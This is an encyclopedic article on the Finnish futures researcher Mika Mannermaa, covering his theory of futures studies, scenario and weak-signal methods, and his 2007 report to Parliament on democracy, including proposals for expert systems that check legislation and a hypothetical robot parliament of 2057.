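# Mika Mannermaa: Finnish futures researcher, consultant and popular author

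## Academic training and the theory of futures research, 1982 to the early 1990s

Mika Mannermaa (2 December 1957 – 9 January 2012) was a Finnish futures researcher who helped establish futures studies as an academic field in Finland and later worked as a consultant and wrote popular books. Futures studies, or futures research, is the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. His exact life dates come from *Mika Mannermaa Mika Tapani Mannermaa* in the bibliographic database literarybibliography.eu, and Koskiaho (2020) gives the same years in *Tulevaisuustutkimus vastaamassa perusongelmiin*.

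Other researchers still return to two parts of Mannermaa's work. One is a report on the future of democracy, written for the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future, which deals with long-term questions. Koskiaho revisited it in 2020 to see how its trends had held up. The other is a theory from around 1990 about how to study a future that may break with the past. Kuosa (2009), in the Turku doctoral thesis *Towards the Dynamic Paradigm of Futures Research*, rated it among "the most solid presentations" of a coming shift in the field and explained why the shift never happened.

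### How the field took hold in Finland

Mannermaa used the terms "scenario" and "megatrend" throughout his writing. A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, meant for comparison with others rather than as a prediction. A megatrend is a large, long-lasting direction of change that is already visible. Heinonen, a professor at the Turku research centre that Mannermaa helped to start, gives climate change, urbanisation and digitalisation as examples in *Foresee the future*. Heinonen adds that the future people prefer need not be the probable one, a difference that much of futures research addresses.

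In Finland the field grew up largely around Pentti Malaska (1934–2012). He trained as an electrical engineer, took a doctorate in energy economics in the mid-1960s and became professor of economic and statistical mathematics at the Turku School of Economics in 1966. According to *Pentti Malaska*, an intellectual biography by Pouru, Wilenius and colleagues, he joined the circle of the Club of Rome in the early 1970s. This international group commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of population, resources and pollution. Malaska became the first chair of the Finnish Society for Futures Studies when it began in 1980. By Kuosa's account, membership rose fast during the 1980s and then settled at around a thousand, which is a lot for a learned society in a small country.

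In 1982 Mannermaa reported on that year's world conference in Stockholm for the Society's journal. In 1983 he and Malaska published an article on world models, and in 1985 they edited a collection on futures research in Finland, to which the philosophers Oiva Ketonen and Georg Henrik von Wright contributed essays on what anyone can know about the future. Both essays clearly influenced Mannermaa's own theory. By the time his article *Futures research and social decision making* (Mannermaa 1986) appeared in the international journal *Futures*, he was a research assistant of the Academy of Finland, working at the Turku School of Economics. By 1987 he also held a licentiate in business economics, a Finnish degree between the master's and the doctorate.

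The Finland Futures Research Centre opened in Turku in 1992 and is now part of the University of Turku. Accounts of who founded it differ a little. *Intellectual Biography of Professor Pentti Malaska Published* (University of Turku, 2017) names only Malaska, while Pouru and colleagues credit both Malaska and Mannermaa. The joint version fits better with Kuosa's staff figures, which start at two people in 1992 and reach eight in 1998 and fifty in 2008. *Finland Futures Research Centre* (Kaskinen, 2017), a director's look back over 25 years, lists Mannermaa as a senior researcher and one of three "driving forces of the first years", with Malaska and Anita Rubin. The early projects were fairly practical and covered scenarios for the City of Turku, environmental decisions in municipalities, energy and carbon dioxide taxes, and changes in working life.

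### A study of the present

Mannermaa (1987) gave his fullest early account of what futures researchers study in *Pehmeä systeemi metodologia tulevaisuuden tutkimuksessa* ("Soft systems methodology in futures research"), an article for the Finnish journal *Hallinnon tutkimus* ("Administrative Studies"). He defined the field as a broad study of the present, made from a special interest in knowing about the future, with due regard to the contingent nature of such knowledge. Four properties follow, and each supports part of the argument.

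Mannermaa held that futures research studies the present, together with what historians already know. He took this view from Ketonen, who thought that one finds out what the future can and cannot be by identifying the factors now at work in life. Åke Sandberg, a Swedish writer on planning, had put it more neatly when he said that one does research *facing* the future, not *about* it.

Futures studies is also instrumental. People always do it to influence a government, a parliament, a company, a municipality or public opinion, so values matter even more than in the social sciences generally. Mannermaa's example was Ossip Flechtheim, who coined the word "futurology" in 1943 and gave the new subject tasks such as preventing war, ending hunger and making society democratic. The subject did not include a search for eternal truths about the future.

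Futures research has to be multidisciplinary, with social science leading, because its questions cross the borders of disciplines and ministries. Mannermaa remarked that predicting solar eclipses, the kind of forecast people do best, matters very little in this field. The important subjects are human action and the beliefs behind it. Formulating a problem may take up a large part of the analysis.

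Finally, the knowledge is contingent in von Wright's sense, in which an event is contingent if events of its kind sometimes happen and sometimes do not. Governments survive some elections and lose others, so a statement about the next election cannot be as certain as one about the next eclipse.

The objection that nobody can study the future usually combines two complaints, that there is nothing to observe and that nobody can check a claim about the future until it is too late to be of use. The definition answers the first quite well, because researchers can observe the present and the historical record. The second is harder to answer, and for this Mannermaa borrowed the idea of the technical norm from the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto. A scenario written as a technical norm is a conditional instruction: if you want this future, and if society at present works in this way, you must choose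 this path. Empirical research cannot supply the goal, just as medical researchers can look for ways to health but leave the question of what health is to philosophers of medicine. Mannermaa argued that the rest of the instruction is true or false and can be judged by the ordinary standards of social science.

This is a good move, but it achieves less than it seems to, because a town that takes a different path never tests the claim about the path it refused. Mannermaa more or less conceded this later in the same article, where he wrote that there are no valid and invalid models of the future, only more and less defensible ones. That is hard to reconcile with the talk of truth values, unless they apply only to the account of the present and of the means available. The Hungarian futures researcher Éva Hideg made a similar point about the whole field in *Implication of Two New Paradigms for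 Futures Studies*, arguing that nobody can verify qualitatively different possible futures and that a critic can check only their logic.

In *Voidaanko tulevaisuudesta tietää?* ("Can one know about the future?"), Niiniluoto took the modest position that an open future limits what science can know of it, but that researchers can still explore it, as a fleet sends scouting boats ahead. Mannermaa's definition supports a similarly modest position. It makes disciplined inquiry possible by giving up the claim to know what will happen. Kuosa (2010), in *Evolution of futures studies*, quotes a later attack by the critic Ziauddin Sardar, who objected to Malaska's hope for a proper science of the future and saw "technocratic determinism" as common among Finnish futurists. Kuosa replied in a footnote that this was partly true, but that he was a Finnish futurist too. Most of Sardar's criticism does not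 apply to Mannermaa's definition, because a study of the present that makes no claim to know what will happen, and whose purpose the researcher admits, is not obviously deterministic.

The 1987 article also sorted futures studies by what the researcher wants from them, using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's division of "knowledge interests". A researcher with a technical interest looks for objective trends, forecasts from them and treats alternatives as irrelevant, as in ordinary business-cycle forecasts. One with a hermeneutic interest seeks shared understanding, and Mannermaa put Alvin Toffler's bestseller *The Third Wave* in this group. One with an emancipatory interest tries to free people from assumptions they did not know they had. *The Limits to Growth* freed people from the 1960s faith in growth. The Bariloche model, a Latin American reply, had the potential to free them from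 the white, Western and well-fed viewpoint of *The Limits to Growth* itself. Researchers doing such work use the probable future only as a point of reference, and usually criticize it.

For practical work, Mannermaa proposed adapting soft systems methodology, which the British systems researcher Peter Checkland had developed for "soft" problems, in which people disagree about what the problem is. The managers of a company or town first describe their situation from several points of view. They then write "root visions", each a one-sentence statement of what the organisation might become. For each root vision, they list what the organisation would have to do, expressed as verbs, and put these actions in logical order. They compare the result with the present, decide which changes are both desirable and acceptable in their culture, and carry them out. An outside consultant only helps to structure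 the work.

One of Mannermaa's examples was a tile manufacturer that makes and sells interior tiles in 1987. In its root visions, the company sells tiles in general by 1990, provides tile services by 1995 and meets needs related to surfacing buildings by 2000. Mannermaa judged a root vision by how many useful ideas it produced later in the process, not by its accuracy. He acknowledged knowing of only one clearly future-oriented project that had applied the method. The article therefore offers little evidence that the method works and is better read as a design for one.

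### The evolutionary approach

A footnote to that article contains an early form of the idea behind Mannermaa's doctoral work. Checkland had drawn up nine conditions that any purposeful system must meet, among them a purpose, a measure of performance and a boundary. The last was long-term stability, meaning that the system returns to its old state after a disturbance. Mannermaa found this condition conservative and limited. The chemist Ilya Prigogine and the systems philosopher Ervin Laszlo had described how a system can reach a breaking point, called a bifurcation, and then settle suddenly and unpredictably into a new kind of stability rather than returning to its old state.

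Mannermaa built on this in a 1991 article in *Futures*, "In Search of an Evolutionary Paradigm for Futures Research", and in a Finnish book on evolutionary futures research. Kuosa lists the book under 1992 as the second volume of the series Acta Futura Fennica. Mannermaa compared three approaches and called them paradigms, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's word for the shared questions and practices that define a discipline in a given period.

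Researchers in the descriptive paradigm extrapolate from past development to make highly probable predictions. According to Kuosa's summary, they work mostly with numbers, cover short periods, and assume that what they study is stable. This is close to what Mannermaa had earlier called the technical interest. Researchers in the scenario paradigm write several alternative scenarios, which are valuable if they improve present decisions, whether or not they come true. Researchers in the evolutionary paradigm try to understand a turbulent world by studying complex systems and general laws of evolution. Mannermaa presented the three paradigms as coexisting, but he clearly placed his hopes in the evolutionary one.

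Hideg, who cites the 1991 article, describes how followers of this approach think change happens. A society, like other complex systems, constantly produces small deviations, which its own mechanisms normally damp. As pressure from the environment and internal tensions and crises build up, these mechanisms eventually fail, and a deviation that would once have died out grows and pushes the whole system off course. Several futures are then possible, and chance and changing values strongly influence which one comes about. The change then spreads through the rest of society, and a new level of development begins.

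Hideg writes that between breaks, researchers can forecast trends reliably with the usual methods. Extending a megatrend is worthwhile in such a period. Researchers cannot forecast the break itself in the ordinary sense, but they may see the tensions that come before it and can describe the branches that might open, which Hideg calls presenting "evolutionary prospects". These tensions do not show when the break will come or which branch the system will take. Irreversibility makes forecasting harder still, because figures collected before the break describe a society that no longer exists.

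In Finland, Malaska had a competing theory of social change, in which an agrarian society gives way to an industrial one, and that in turn to a society built on services and intangible needs. Kuosa's thesis includes a study of this theory, in which a period of crisis, comparable to a bifurcation, separates each stage from the next. The theory shares a vocabulary with Prigogine's work, but the two conflict over prediction. Naming the next stage in advance means claiming to know which branch society will take, and on a strict reading of Prigogine nobody can know that. A futurist who uses both has to say which one a given forecast relies on.

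Other futures researchers found the evolutionary approach hard to use. Kuosa called the third paradigm "a problematic one". Sixteen years after Mannermaa's book, it had not become the dominant practice he had expected, and its popularity had fallen since the early 1990s. Kuosa gave mostly practical reasons: the approach was difficult and slow to adopt, it challenged the principles on which foresight work rested, and money for new methods was short. The most damaging reason was that its promoters never produced models that tied the findings of complexity research to futures studies. The Italian futurist Eleonora Masini had predicted in 1989 that the field would stick to its existing methods with small variations, and Kuosa judged that forecast quite correct.

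The word "paradigm" is also disputed. Kuosa thought it more accurate to call rival schools of this kind "approaches", because on a strict reading of Kuhn only one paradigm can prevail in a science at a time. That dispute is partly about labels. Hideg, though sympathetic to the approach, had deeper reservations. Its followers had not worked out how to show that a picture of the future was wrong, how to combine old and new methods, or where the approach stopped applying. The last of these seems the most serious for a working forecaster. If ordinary forecasting is sound between breaks and useless during them, a forecaster needs to know which kind of period it is, and neither the theory of bifurcations nor the scenario methods of the time gave a dependable test for that.

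## Consultancy, columns and the books on scenarios and weak signals, 1990s to 2004

By the end of the 1990s, Mannermaa was an independent consultant advising bodies such as ministries and municipalities, which had to make plans whether or not a sharp change was coming. His fairly practical advice was to prepare for several futures at once and watch for small signs of change.

It is uncertain when Mannermaa left the Turku centre. His firm, Tulevaisuudentutkimus Mannermaa Oy ("Futures Research Mannermaa Ltd"), existed by 2000, when it and two units of the state research centre VTT produced a study of how information technology affects travel. The Ministry of Transport published it. *Democracy in the Turmoil of the Future* (Mannermaa 2007), a report to Parliament, lists the study in its bibliography but does not give the firm's founding year.

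The same bibliography lists a 1999 survey on the future of municipalities, published by their national association, and a 2005 report on North Karelia in 2025, published by that region's council. Koskiaho describes Mannermaa's later position at Parliament's Committee for the Future as that of an outside researcher. These are all public bodies, but consultants rarely publish what they write for companies, so the list may not be representative of his business as a whole.

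Mannermaa also wrote for general readers. *Tulevaisuus – murroksesta mosaiikkiin* ("The future: from transition to mosaic", 1993) was partly about the idea of progress, and in *Kvanttihyppy tulevaisuuteen?* ("A quantum leap into the future?", 1998) he argued that the existing model of democracy belonged to the industrial age. He contributed articles to *Futura*, the journal of the Finnish Society for Futures Studies, and gave papers at meetings of futures researchers in Prague in 2005 and Toronto in 2006. Columns and broadcasts are harder to document. The 2007 bibliography lists none, but it was compiled for a report on democracy and would not be expected to include them.

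### From surroundings to strategy

In 1998 Mannermaa explained how scenarios lead to strategy in the introduction to *Tietoyhteiskunta 2005* ("Information society 2005"), a report for Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund (Linturi, Mannermaa and Hannula 1998). The report was meant to help Sitra renew the national information society strategy. In 1999 he published *Tulevaisuuden hallinta* ("Managing the future"), a book on scenarios in strategy work, in a business series.

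In Mannermaa's account, an organisation can do little or nothing about some of the changes around it, but it can still partly influence its own future. It has more influence if it understands those changes and has worked out its long-term goals, and its strategy comes from combining that understanding with those goals.

A futures table is the tool for studying the surroundings. Each row holds an important variable, and the columns hold the values it might take, in numbers or words. Mannermaa warned that filling in such a table looks mechanical but is very demanding. Linturi and colleagues used about a hundred variables in ten themes, including values, the economy, security and gene technology.

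A scenario combines values from different rows into one coherent picture. With a hundred rows and only three values in each, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible combinations, so the table cannot produce the scenarios by itself. Linturi and colleagues chose four whose likelihood a public decision-maker could noticeably affect:

- In the market-driven information society, the state shrinks its role and trusts markets to reconcile people's needs with what is possible.
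- In the publicly steered one, the state competes openly in the world and actively builds up the country's strengths.
- In the society of regional restrictions, the state tries to keep out international crime and protect its tax base with more national laws and controls.
- In the society of market disturbances, nobody has a strategy. Tax revenue shrinks, rules change too slowly and markets keep breaking down.

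The European Union develops differently across the scenarios. In the market-driven scenario it grows slowly. Under public steering it takes on federal features and admits the Baltic states and the former socialist countries of central and eastern Europe. In the scenario of market disturbances it expands quickly but unites only to free up markets, and new technology becomes an unregulated "wild west".

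The last step is to read each scenario from one's own position. Mannermaa told readers to ask what it would mean for their industry, municipality or family if the scenario came true, and what they should then do. He did not think it very useful to ask which scenario was most likely, because the future that arrives is always scenario number n+1, one outside the set. A government can try to bring about the scenario it prefers. If another becomes more likely, the government can still use that scenario's strengths and limit the damage.

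Scenarios like these are useful only to the extent that they improve decisions. In May 1998, with the strategy still under revision, Linturi and colleagues could not yet point to any decisions that theirs had improved. Their choice of scenarios also reflects a political judgment. They describe the society of market disturbances as one that nobody could reasonably want, and attribute it to failed market-led policy. No scenario shows public steering failing as badly, although the one with regional restrictions, where people lead double lives, both obeying and evading the rules, comes fairly close.

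### Weak signals

A futures table can hold only the variables that its makers have thought of. In *Heikoista signaaleista vahva tulevaisuus* ("A strong future from weak signals", 2004), Mannermaa turned to what they might have missed. Uskali (2005), in *Paying Attention to Weak Signals*, quotes him calling the subject "one of the most fascinating questions in future research". The book seems to have ranged well beyond method. The library record of Tapio Tamminen's review in *Futura*, *Heikot ja vähän vahvemmat signaalit* (Tamminen 2004), lists the review under biotechnology, genetic engineering and social philosophy as well as futures research.

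According to a doctoral thesis by the Finnish futures researcher Elina Hiltunen, *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen 2010), the book defines weak signals as phenomena that are just sprouting and have no recognisable past. They typically have a low probability of taking effect but a huge potential influence.

A weak signal, unlike a trend, has no past, so a forecaster cannot plot it, measure its speed or extend it. It may still become a trend, and eventually a megatrend. This definition fits the evolutionary theory rather well, because if society damps most small deviations, most weak signals should come to nothing.

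In the 2007 report Mannermaa illustrated the idea with personal computing. In the 1970s people still predicted that the world had room for only a few computers, which governments and giant companies would use through terminals. A few young men running garage companies in Silicon Valley thought that small firms and even individuals needed to process information too, which was a strange idea at the time. Personal computers were a novelty in the 1980s, and by 2007 everyone took them for granted. Mannermaa followed the sociologist Bart van Steenbergen in calling Silicon Valley at least as much a social innovation as a technical one.

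### Ansoff before, Hiltunen after

The American strategy theorist Igor Ansoff had introduced the idea of weak signals in the mid-1970s to help companies act before a threat or opportunity became obvious. In his scheme, knowledge of a change improves in five stages, and Hiltunen retells the example of the transistor. In the 1930s people only sensed turbulence in electronics. In the 1940s they knew its source, the conduction of electricity in solids. William Shockley and colleagues at Bell Telephone's laboratory then built a prototype, which gave the change a concrete shape. Next, companies such as Texas Instruments worked out how to manufacture transistors and whom to sell them to. People could forecast the results only after that.

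Ansoff thus placed the weakness in managers' knowledge, while Mannermaa placed it in the phenomenon, which is young and small. Hiltunen still groups the two together because both treat the signal as the emerging issue itself. She instead defines a weak signal as a first sign of an emerging issue, one that few people can see yet, and she separates the issue from the signals about it and from people's interpretations of those signals. By her definition, personal computing was the issue, and an early article about a garage company would have been a signal. The distinction is useful because publicity about a change can far outpace the change itself, so Hiltunen advises going back to primary sources.

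She also objected to Mannermaa's use of "wild card" as a synonym for weak signal in the 1999 book. A wild card is a sudden, surprising event with large consequences, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas a weak signal is something small that already exists and may help people foresee a change. The 2004 definition, which refers to low probability and huge potential, still reads a little like a description of a wild card.

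Terminology in the field was generally loose. The Finnish researcher M. Moijanen, whom Hiltunen cites, concluded in 2003 that researchers agreed on only one property of a weak signal, that it is the first sign of a possible change. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals* (2012), grant that Ansoff's concept lacked an accurate definition but argue that futures researchers have since deepened it and made it easier to apply.

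### Collecting and judging

*Heikkoja signaaleja tulevaisuudesta* ("Weak signals from the future"), a guide for Sitra by Poussa and Ylikoski (2025), uses Hiltunen's definition and sets out a routine for organisations. A group chooses a topic that is not too narrow and spends a few weeks noting things that strike its members as odd, surprising, ridiculous or outrageous. Each note needs a headline, a short description and a source. The more varied the observers, the better. To get away from their usual reading, they look for things that have happened elsewhere and are hard to imagine at home, things few people know about yet, and things people find hard to discuss.

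The group interprets the notes only afterwards. A single signal may be due to chance, but several that point the same way are better evidence of a real change. Poussa and Ylikoski recommend combining signals from different categories, such as a technical novelty and a change in values or behaviour. The group then asks what would follow if the signal became mainstream.

They accept that whether a signal is weak depends on the observer. Japanese foresight experts listed people's wish to swim in cold water after a sauna as a weak signal, but hardly anyone in Finland would find it remarkable. Mannermaa's phrase "no recognisable past" has the same difficulty, since it does not specify who has to recognise the past.

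His definition also makes probability a poor filter, because it would exclude every good candidate. In 1998 he had already argued that an unlikely scenario deserves attention if the threat or opportunity is large enough. His example was tens of thousands of political and environmental refugees arriving in Finland every year, which he considered possible but not very probable in the coming decades. The same rule is harder to apply to signals, because one can imagine enormous consequences for almost any oddity, and an organisation can prepare for only a few of them.

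### The problem of hindsight

The main objection is that people recognise weak signals only afterwards. Uskali found many studies of them "flavoured with the wisdom of hindsight" and noted that Ansoff had presented no research results to support the theory. Mannermaa's computing example has the same weakness, because he chose it knowing the outcome. He added that it is hard to find even one megatrend that was already large when it began. That is surely true, but it does not show how many small beginnings become big changes, which an organisation needs to know when it is looking at many signals.

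Since the 1960s, researchers in international politics have built early warning systems, mostly using news agency headlines. Uskali points out that these systems missed the collapse of communism, and thinks this was partly because anything that reaches a headline is already a fairly strong signal.

For his own study, Uskali read all 87 stories in the 12 February 2004 issue of the Finnish business daily *Kauppalehti* and marked 32 weak signals. He classed 21 of them as "almost certain", mostly cautious remarks about the coming year at the end of stories on company results. Only three were pure hunches. The study shows that a reader can mark signals before knowing the outcome. But Uskali sorted them by how certain they sounded, so the count doesn't show how many proved correct, and he relied on his own judgment as a journalist to identify them.

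Defenders of the method have several replies. Holopainen and Toivonen write that researchers have now specified how to identify, collect and interpret signals, and that there are a number of empirical examples. Pierre Rossel, a critic whom Hiltunen cites, worried that observers read their own hopes and fears into what they see, and proposed that they state their assumptions as part of identifying a signal. Ansoff expected the information to be vague at first and to improve with time, which suggests a company should commit little early and more later. Poussa and Ylikoski put less weight on prediction and use signals mainly to challenge what people assume about the future.

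This last reply is the most convincing. A collection of signals can be useful for widening a discussion even if most of them lead nowhere. But collecting them is then no longer a forecasting method, and "a strong future from weak signals" is an overstatement. Hiltunen herself concedes that nobody can measure a signal's absolute strength, or know when it first appears how the underlying issue will develop. To show that the method also predicts, researchers would have to record their signals in advance and later count the failures as well as the successes.

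### The complaint of 1997

Mannermaa once published an expectation of this kind and returned to it ten years later. In a 1997 article in *Futura*, "The information society is an ideological phenomenon", he complained that the debate about the information society lacked ideology. Finnish ministries and committees had been producing strategies for years, and people treated the subject as a technical matter that more or less everybody supported and that required learning to use new tools. Mannermaa thought it involved social tensions and choices, and expected these to appear "before long" as political movements and power struggles. The Greens, in his view the last significant movement of industrial society, had politicised the environment, but nobody had yet politicised the information society.

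He also criticised his own profession for writing detailed economic and technological scenarios but covering politics with slogans such as "direct democracy is on the increase". The report for Sitra a year later partly addressed this, because its scenarios differ mainly in how much the state leaves to the market. But they still describe strategies for a government to choose from, with much less about who would fight over the choice.

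In the 2007 report Mannermaa quoted the complaint and asked whether the situation had changed in ten years. "Not really," he answered. Neither an impressive new ideology nor an information society party with rapidly growing support had appeared. He still expected new ideologies and listed some that might emerge.

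## The report to Parliament on democracy and machine decision-making, 2005 to 2007

*Democracy in the Turmoil of the Future* was commissioned from Mannermaa by the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future. The occasion was the centenary of the single-chamber Parliament, which first met in 1907. Jyrki Katainen, the committee's chair at the time, wrote in the foreword that it had touched on democracy in many ways but took up the subject directly only as its term was ending. The committee grew out of a 1992 motion in which 167 members of Parliament asked the government to report on Finland's long-term development. Parliament set up a temporary committee in 1993 to draft its replies to the government, and the committee became permanent with the new constitution in 2000.

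Work on the report began in 2005, when futures researchers from several countries answered an e-mail survey in the spring and commented on a long article by Mannermaa in the autumn. He also discussed the theme at conferences, including ones in Prague and Toronto. The annex names 39 experts but does not separate those who answered questions from those who took part in a conference session. The survey is therefore better understood as a source of ideas than as a measure of expert opinion.

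The committee launched a companion volume, *Democracy and Futures*, at the Pori Jazz festival in July 2006. Mannermaa edited it with Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawai'i, and Paula Tiihonen, the committee's counsel. In the review essay *Futures of Democracy*, Doughty (2014) counts seventeen chapters by authors from thirteen countries, most of them social scientists. Dator asks in the title of his chapter whether America will ever become a democracy. Katainen singled out the volume's idea of "every man's weapon of mass destruction" as a new problem for governments.

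Mannermaa took sole responsibility for the report. In the Finnish original, *Demokratia tulevaisuuden myllerryksessä*, he called it a *tulevaisuuspuheenvuoro*, roughly a speaker's contribution to a debate about the future. Most of it concerns the years up to 2017, the centenary of Finnish independence. A sketchier part extends to 2107, two hundred years after Parliament's first session. Mannermaa suspected that anyone who read it fifty years later would find it far too cautious.

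### Powers, stages and delays

Mannermaa borrowed his definition of democracy from Dator, under which everyone affected by what an organisation does can influence it constantly and with equal opportunities. An election every four years does not meet this standard, which also covers workplaces, schools and even families.

In his account, three powers shape a society: the state (*kratos*), the market (*oikos*) and civil society (*demos*). The Nordic countries are somewhere in the middle. The "American dream" leans towards the market, and Soviet-style socialism relied on the state, with no real market or civil society. One power can grow at the expense of the others, or two can grow at the expense of the third, as in the oil company Shell's 2005 global scenarios.

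Mannermaa saw a sequence of stages behind these shifts, with each stage named after its typical technology. Agrarian society lasted 6,000 to 7,000 years and industrial society 250. He gave the information society 50 years and the next stage, the biosociety, 25. In the biosociety, people would use bio-, material and nanotechnologies to change living things, including themselves. A "fusion society" would follow, but his diagram has question marks in place of its length. Machines would then have living parts, living creatures would have mechanical parts, and nobody would distinguish farm technology from information technology.

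A new stage keeps the essential parts of the earlier ones but needs far fewer people to run them. The share of the Finnish labour force working in primary production fell from 70 per cent in 1903 to 5 per cent in 2003. A new stage also applies its own methods to the earlier ones, as industrial society did when it industrialised farming.

Like Malaska's theory of stages, the scheme fits poorly with the evolutionary approach, which Mannermaa still cited as its basis. He partly allowed for this by calling the biosociety hypothetical and saying that history, human goals and coincidence would determine what it was like. The lengths of the stages are harder to defend, because they extend a pattern from two finished stages and one unfinished one.

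Mannermaa argued that politics had not caught up with the change from industrial to information society. An industrial worker typically belonged to one class for life, read that class's newspapers and voted for its party. In the information society, people belong to many small "tribes" based on work, lifestyle, religion or a hobby, and some of these exist only online. Majority voting then becomes a problem because chance majorities may start to oppress minorities. He wanted a "democracy of minorities", with laws that let very different ways of life exist side by side.

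The political parties still reflected the conflicts between farmers, workers and owners. Mannermaa explained this delay by drawing on Karl Marx and on the American sociologist William Ogburn, who had argued that culture and politics change later than the material basis of society. People had accepted that a new age brings new companies, he wrote, but not yet that it brings new parties. He expected the old parties to dominate Parliament for several more terms and then wither over the decades.

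Majorities may not have disappeared. Mannermaa himself quoted the Finnish political scientist Olavi Borg, who believed that the poor and badly educated masses of a century ago had become a fairly well-off majority that governs through its own organisations, and that the people left behind are too scattered to unite. Both descriptions can be true, since people may have similar incomes and little else in common, but they suggest different remedies. The problem Borg described is a comfortable majority that neglects a minority, and new voting technology does not obviously help with that.

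### Alpha, beta and gamma

The three scenarios look 15 to 20 years ahead, and Mannermaa called them simplistic and perhaps provocative caricatures.

In alpha, environmental threats and fast economic change push governments to build a global democracy. The European Union gets something like a constitution, welfare states reform and survive, and the first significant global referendum, on resources, is held in 2019. Strong world governance emerges 30 to 50 years from the time of writing.

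Beta is a world of market liberalism. Multinational companies outgrow governments, networks of company directors set the main rules, and people soon forget the Nordic welfare state. The economy does well and inequality is high, but enough people prosper to prevent widespread unrest.

In gamma the world divides into cultural and religious blocks that trade less and give up looking for common values. Europe becomes a lively federation with a baby boom, and the United States turns inward and more religious. The blocks are in tension but not in open conflict.

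His preference for alpha appears in the theses for the period after 2017. He called regional blocs clearly worse than global democracy, and the remaining alternatives worse still or outright disasters. He reasoned that no single state can manage the climate, the oceans, scarce resources or worldwide companies. He also noted the paradox that people need global democracy partly to protect them from the commercial giants that have developed inside democracies.

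Machine intelligence has no part in government in any of the three scenarios. In alpha and gamma, human citizens make decisions online. Mannermaa's ideas about machines that make decisions appear in a survey of possible ideologies and in a few of the long-term theses and proposals.

### Who counts as a citizen

The survey of ideologies runs from neo-Marxism and religious politics to "Potterism", the wish to live in a fairy tale. Mannermaa treated these as small beginnings that might or might not grow. One was transhumanism, the view that technology may and should extend human abilities and lifespan. Its supporters were willing to consider implants, genetic changes to memory and intelligence, and life without a fixed limit.

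The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, reported only 3,000 members in 2005, though they lived in more than 100 countries. In August 2006 transhumanists held a conference in Helsinki, which others could follow from an island in Second Life, an online virtual world. Mannermaa wrote that transhumanists were not oddballs and that their long-term importance deserved attention. He said he was not one of them, although he supported in principle the wise use of intelligent new technology.

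Mannermaa's criticism was political. He found the transhumanists' call for a social order that could put responsible decisions into effect underdeveloped, even naive. Democracy does not always produce responsible decisions, so a movement that wants an order guaranteed to produce them has to explain what it would do when voters choose otherwise. The transhumanists' declaration, as he summarised it, did not explain this.

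Mannermaa expected the main pressure for biotechnology to come from people with more ordinary motives, such as relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, cancer or Parkinson's disease. They might organise around a claimed right to treatment, form global movements or parties, and try to break religious and other taboos that slow research. They seem a more likely political force than transhumanists, because they are numerous and already know what they want.

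In long-term thesis 18, gene therapy and genetic enhancement become routine, and for the next few decades much democratic debate is about where to set limits. In the very long term, enhancement may have changed people so much that the debate moves to who has democratic influence at all, with what rights and in what circumstances.

The thesis creates a problem for the definition taken from Dator, which gives influence to every person affected by a decision. That definition settles who may take part as long as everyone agrees who is a person, but not once some people are heavily altered. Elsewhere Mannermaa mentioned, half as jokes, rights for intelligent robots and a freedom movement for gorillas with enhanced intelligence, which raise the same problem. He did not propose a test for who may take part, and it is hard to see how a vote could supply one, since somebody must first decide who votes.

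### Systems that check decisions

The long chapter on the new stages of the information society contains little about machine intelligence. It mostly uses "intelligence" to mean small networked computers in tyres, walls and pill boxes. A washing machine, for example, would set its own programme, and an aircraft engine would order a spare part. This is the background to the idea of "Some Brother", monitoring by many parties at once. Mannermaa included the artificial intelligence expert in a list of future professions, along with the avatar consultant and the designer of artificial organs. The singularity, the idea that technological change will accelerate beyond human control or understanding, appears only in an endnote that refers readers to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

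In the chapter on democratic influence, Mannermaa printed a bolder timetable from the Czech information technology expert Bohumir Stedron, without arguing for or against it. Stedron had predicted in 2004 that between 2010 and 2020 all legislation in the most advanced countries, including Finland, would rely heavily on expert systems based on artificial intelligence. He also predicted that some robots would receive human rights by law in the 2020s, and that it would be possible to copy anyone's intelligence in the 2030s.

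Mannermaa is more cautious in his own thesis 17, which places expert systems after 2017 and gives them a limited role. They would communicate fluently with politicians, immediately estimate the long-term consequences of a decision, and check whether decisions are consistent. Politicians could still make an illogical decision, but only knowingly. He added that perfect systems would never exist.

He turned this into two proposals. The Government Institute for Economic Research would build models that show what each party's long-term programme would lead to, so that voters could compare them. It could also develop expert systems that compare the likely consequences of a planned decision with its stated purpose. He reasoned that in a complicated society a programme can easily produce the opposite of what its supporters intended.

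The idea closely resembles the technical norm of 1987, in that politicians would supply the goal and the system would check whether the path leads there. This division of labour also fits Mannermaa's general view of experts. He thought modern society could not do without them, but that they must stay in their role and not control it.

In practice the division is less clear. A consistency check needs a stated goal, but parties often agree on a measure because they do not have to agree on its purpose. A coalition may pass a fuel tax that one member wants for the climate and another for the revenue, and someone would have to tell the system which aim to test it against. Estimating consequences also requires a model of how society works, and according to Mannermaa's own theory, such models fail when a society reaches a breaking point, just when politicians would most want help.

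Whoever builds the model therefore has some influence over policy. Mannermaa saw this danger in futures reports to Parliament and wanted several competing producers for them, but he named only one institute to develop the expert systems. He also did not apply his own warning about complexity to his proposal, although a system that every law has to pass through would be one more thing that could fail. In the information society chapter, he observed that safety systems need further safety systems, until the whole can be more fragile than before, and he gave the computer worms and power cuts of August 2003 as examples of what can go wrong.

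### The robot parliament of 2057

In thesis 17 people still make the decisions, but in the passage on robots Mannermaa considered what would happen if they did not. He began by asking whether robots might make decisions in the future, leaving people free for other things, "such as their lives". The idea is more attractive than it sounds because he had already called it wishful thinking to suppose that people would spend ever more time on politics, writing that many of the brightest have demanding jobs and bird-watching trips.

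The report then describes a scenario for 2057 in which 77 robots with artificial intelligence sit in the Finnish Parliament. Like C-3PO in *Star Wars*, they have values and feelings of their own, and they support different political schools. A robot speaker gives the floor equally to left and right, keeps to the timetable and occasionally reprimands members for their language or dress. Robot ministers sit on their own benches and answer difficult questions.

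Mannermaa then rejected the picture as not credible. He argued that decision-making is purely immaterial, consisting of information that flows in several directions and has traditionally passed through human beings. Wise men once had to travel to meet face to face, but telephones, faxes, video conferences and the internet have gradually removed that need.

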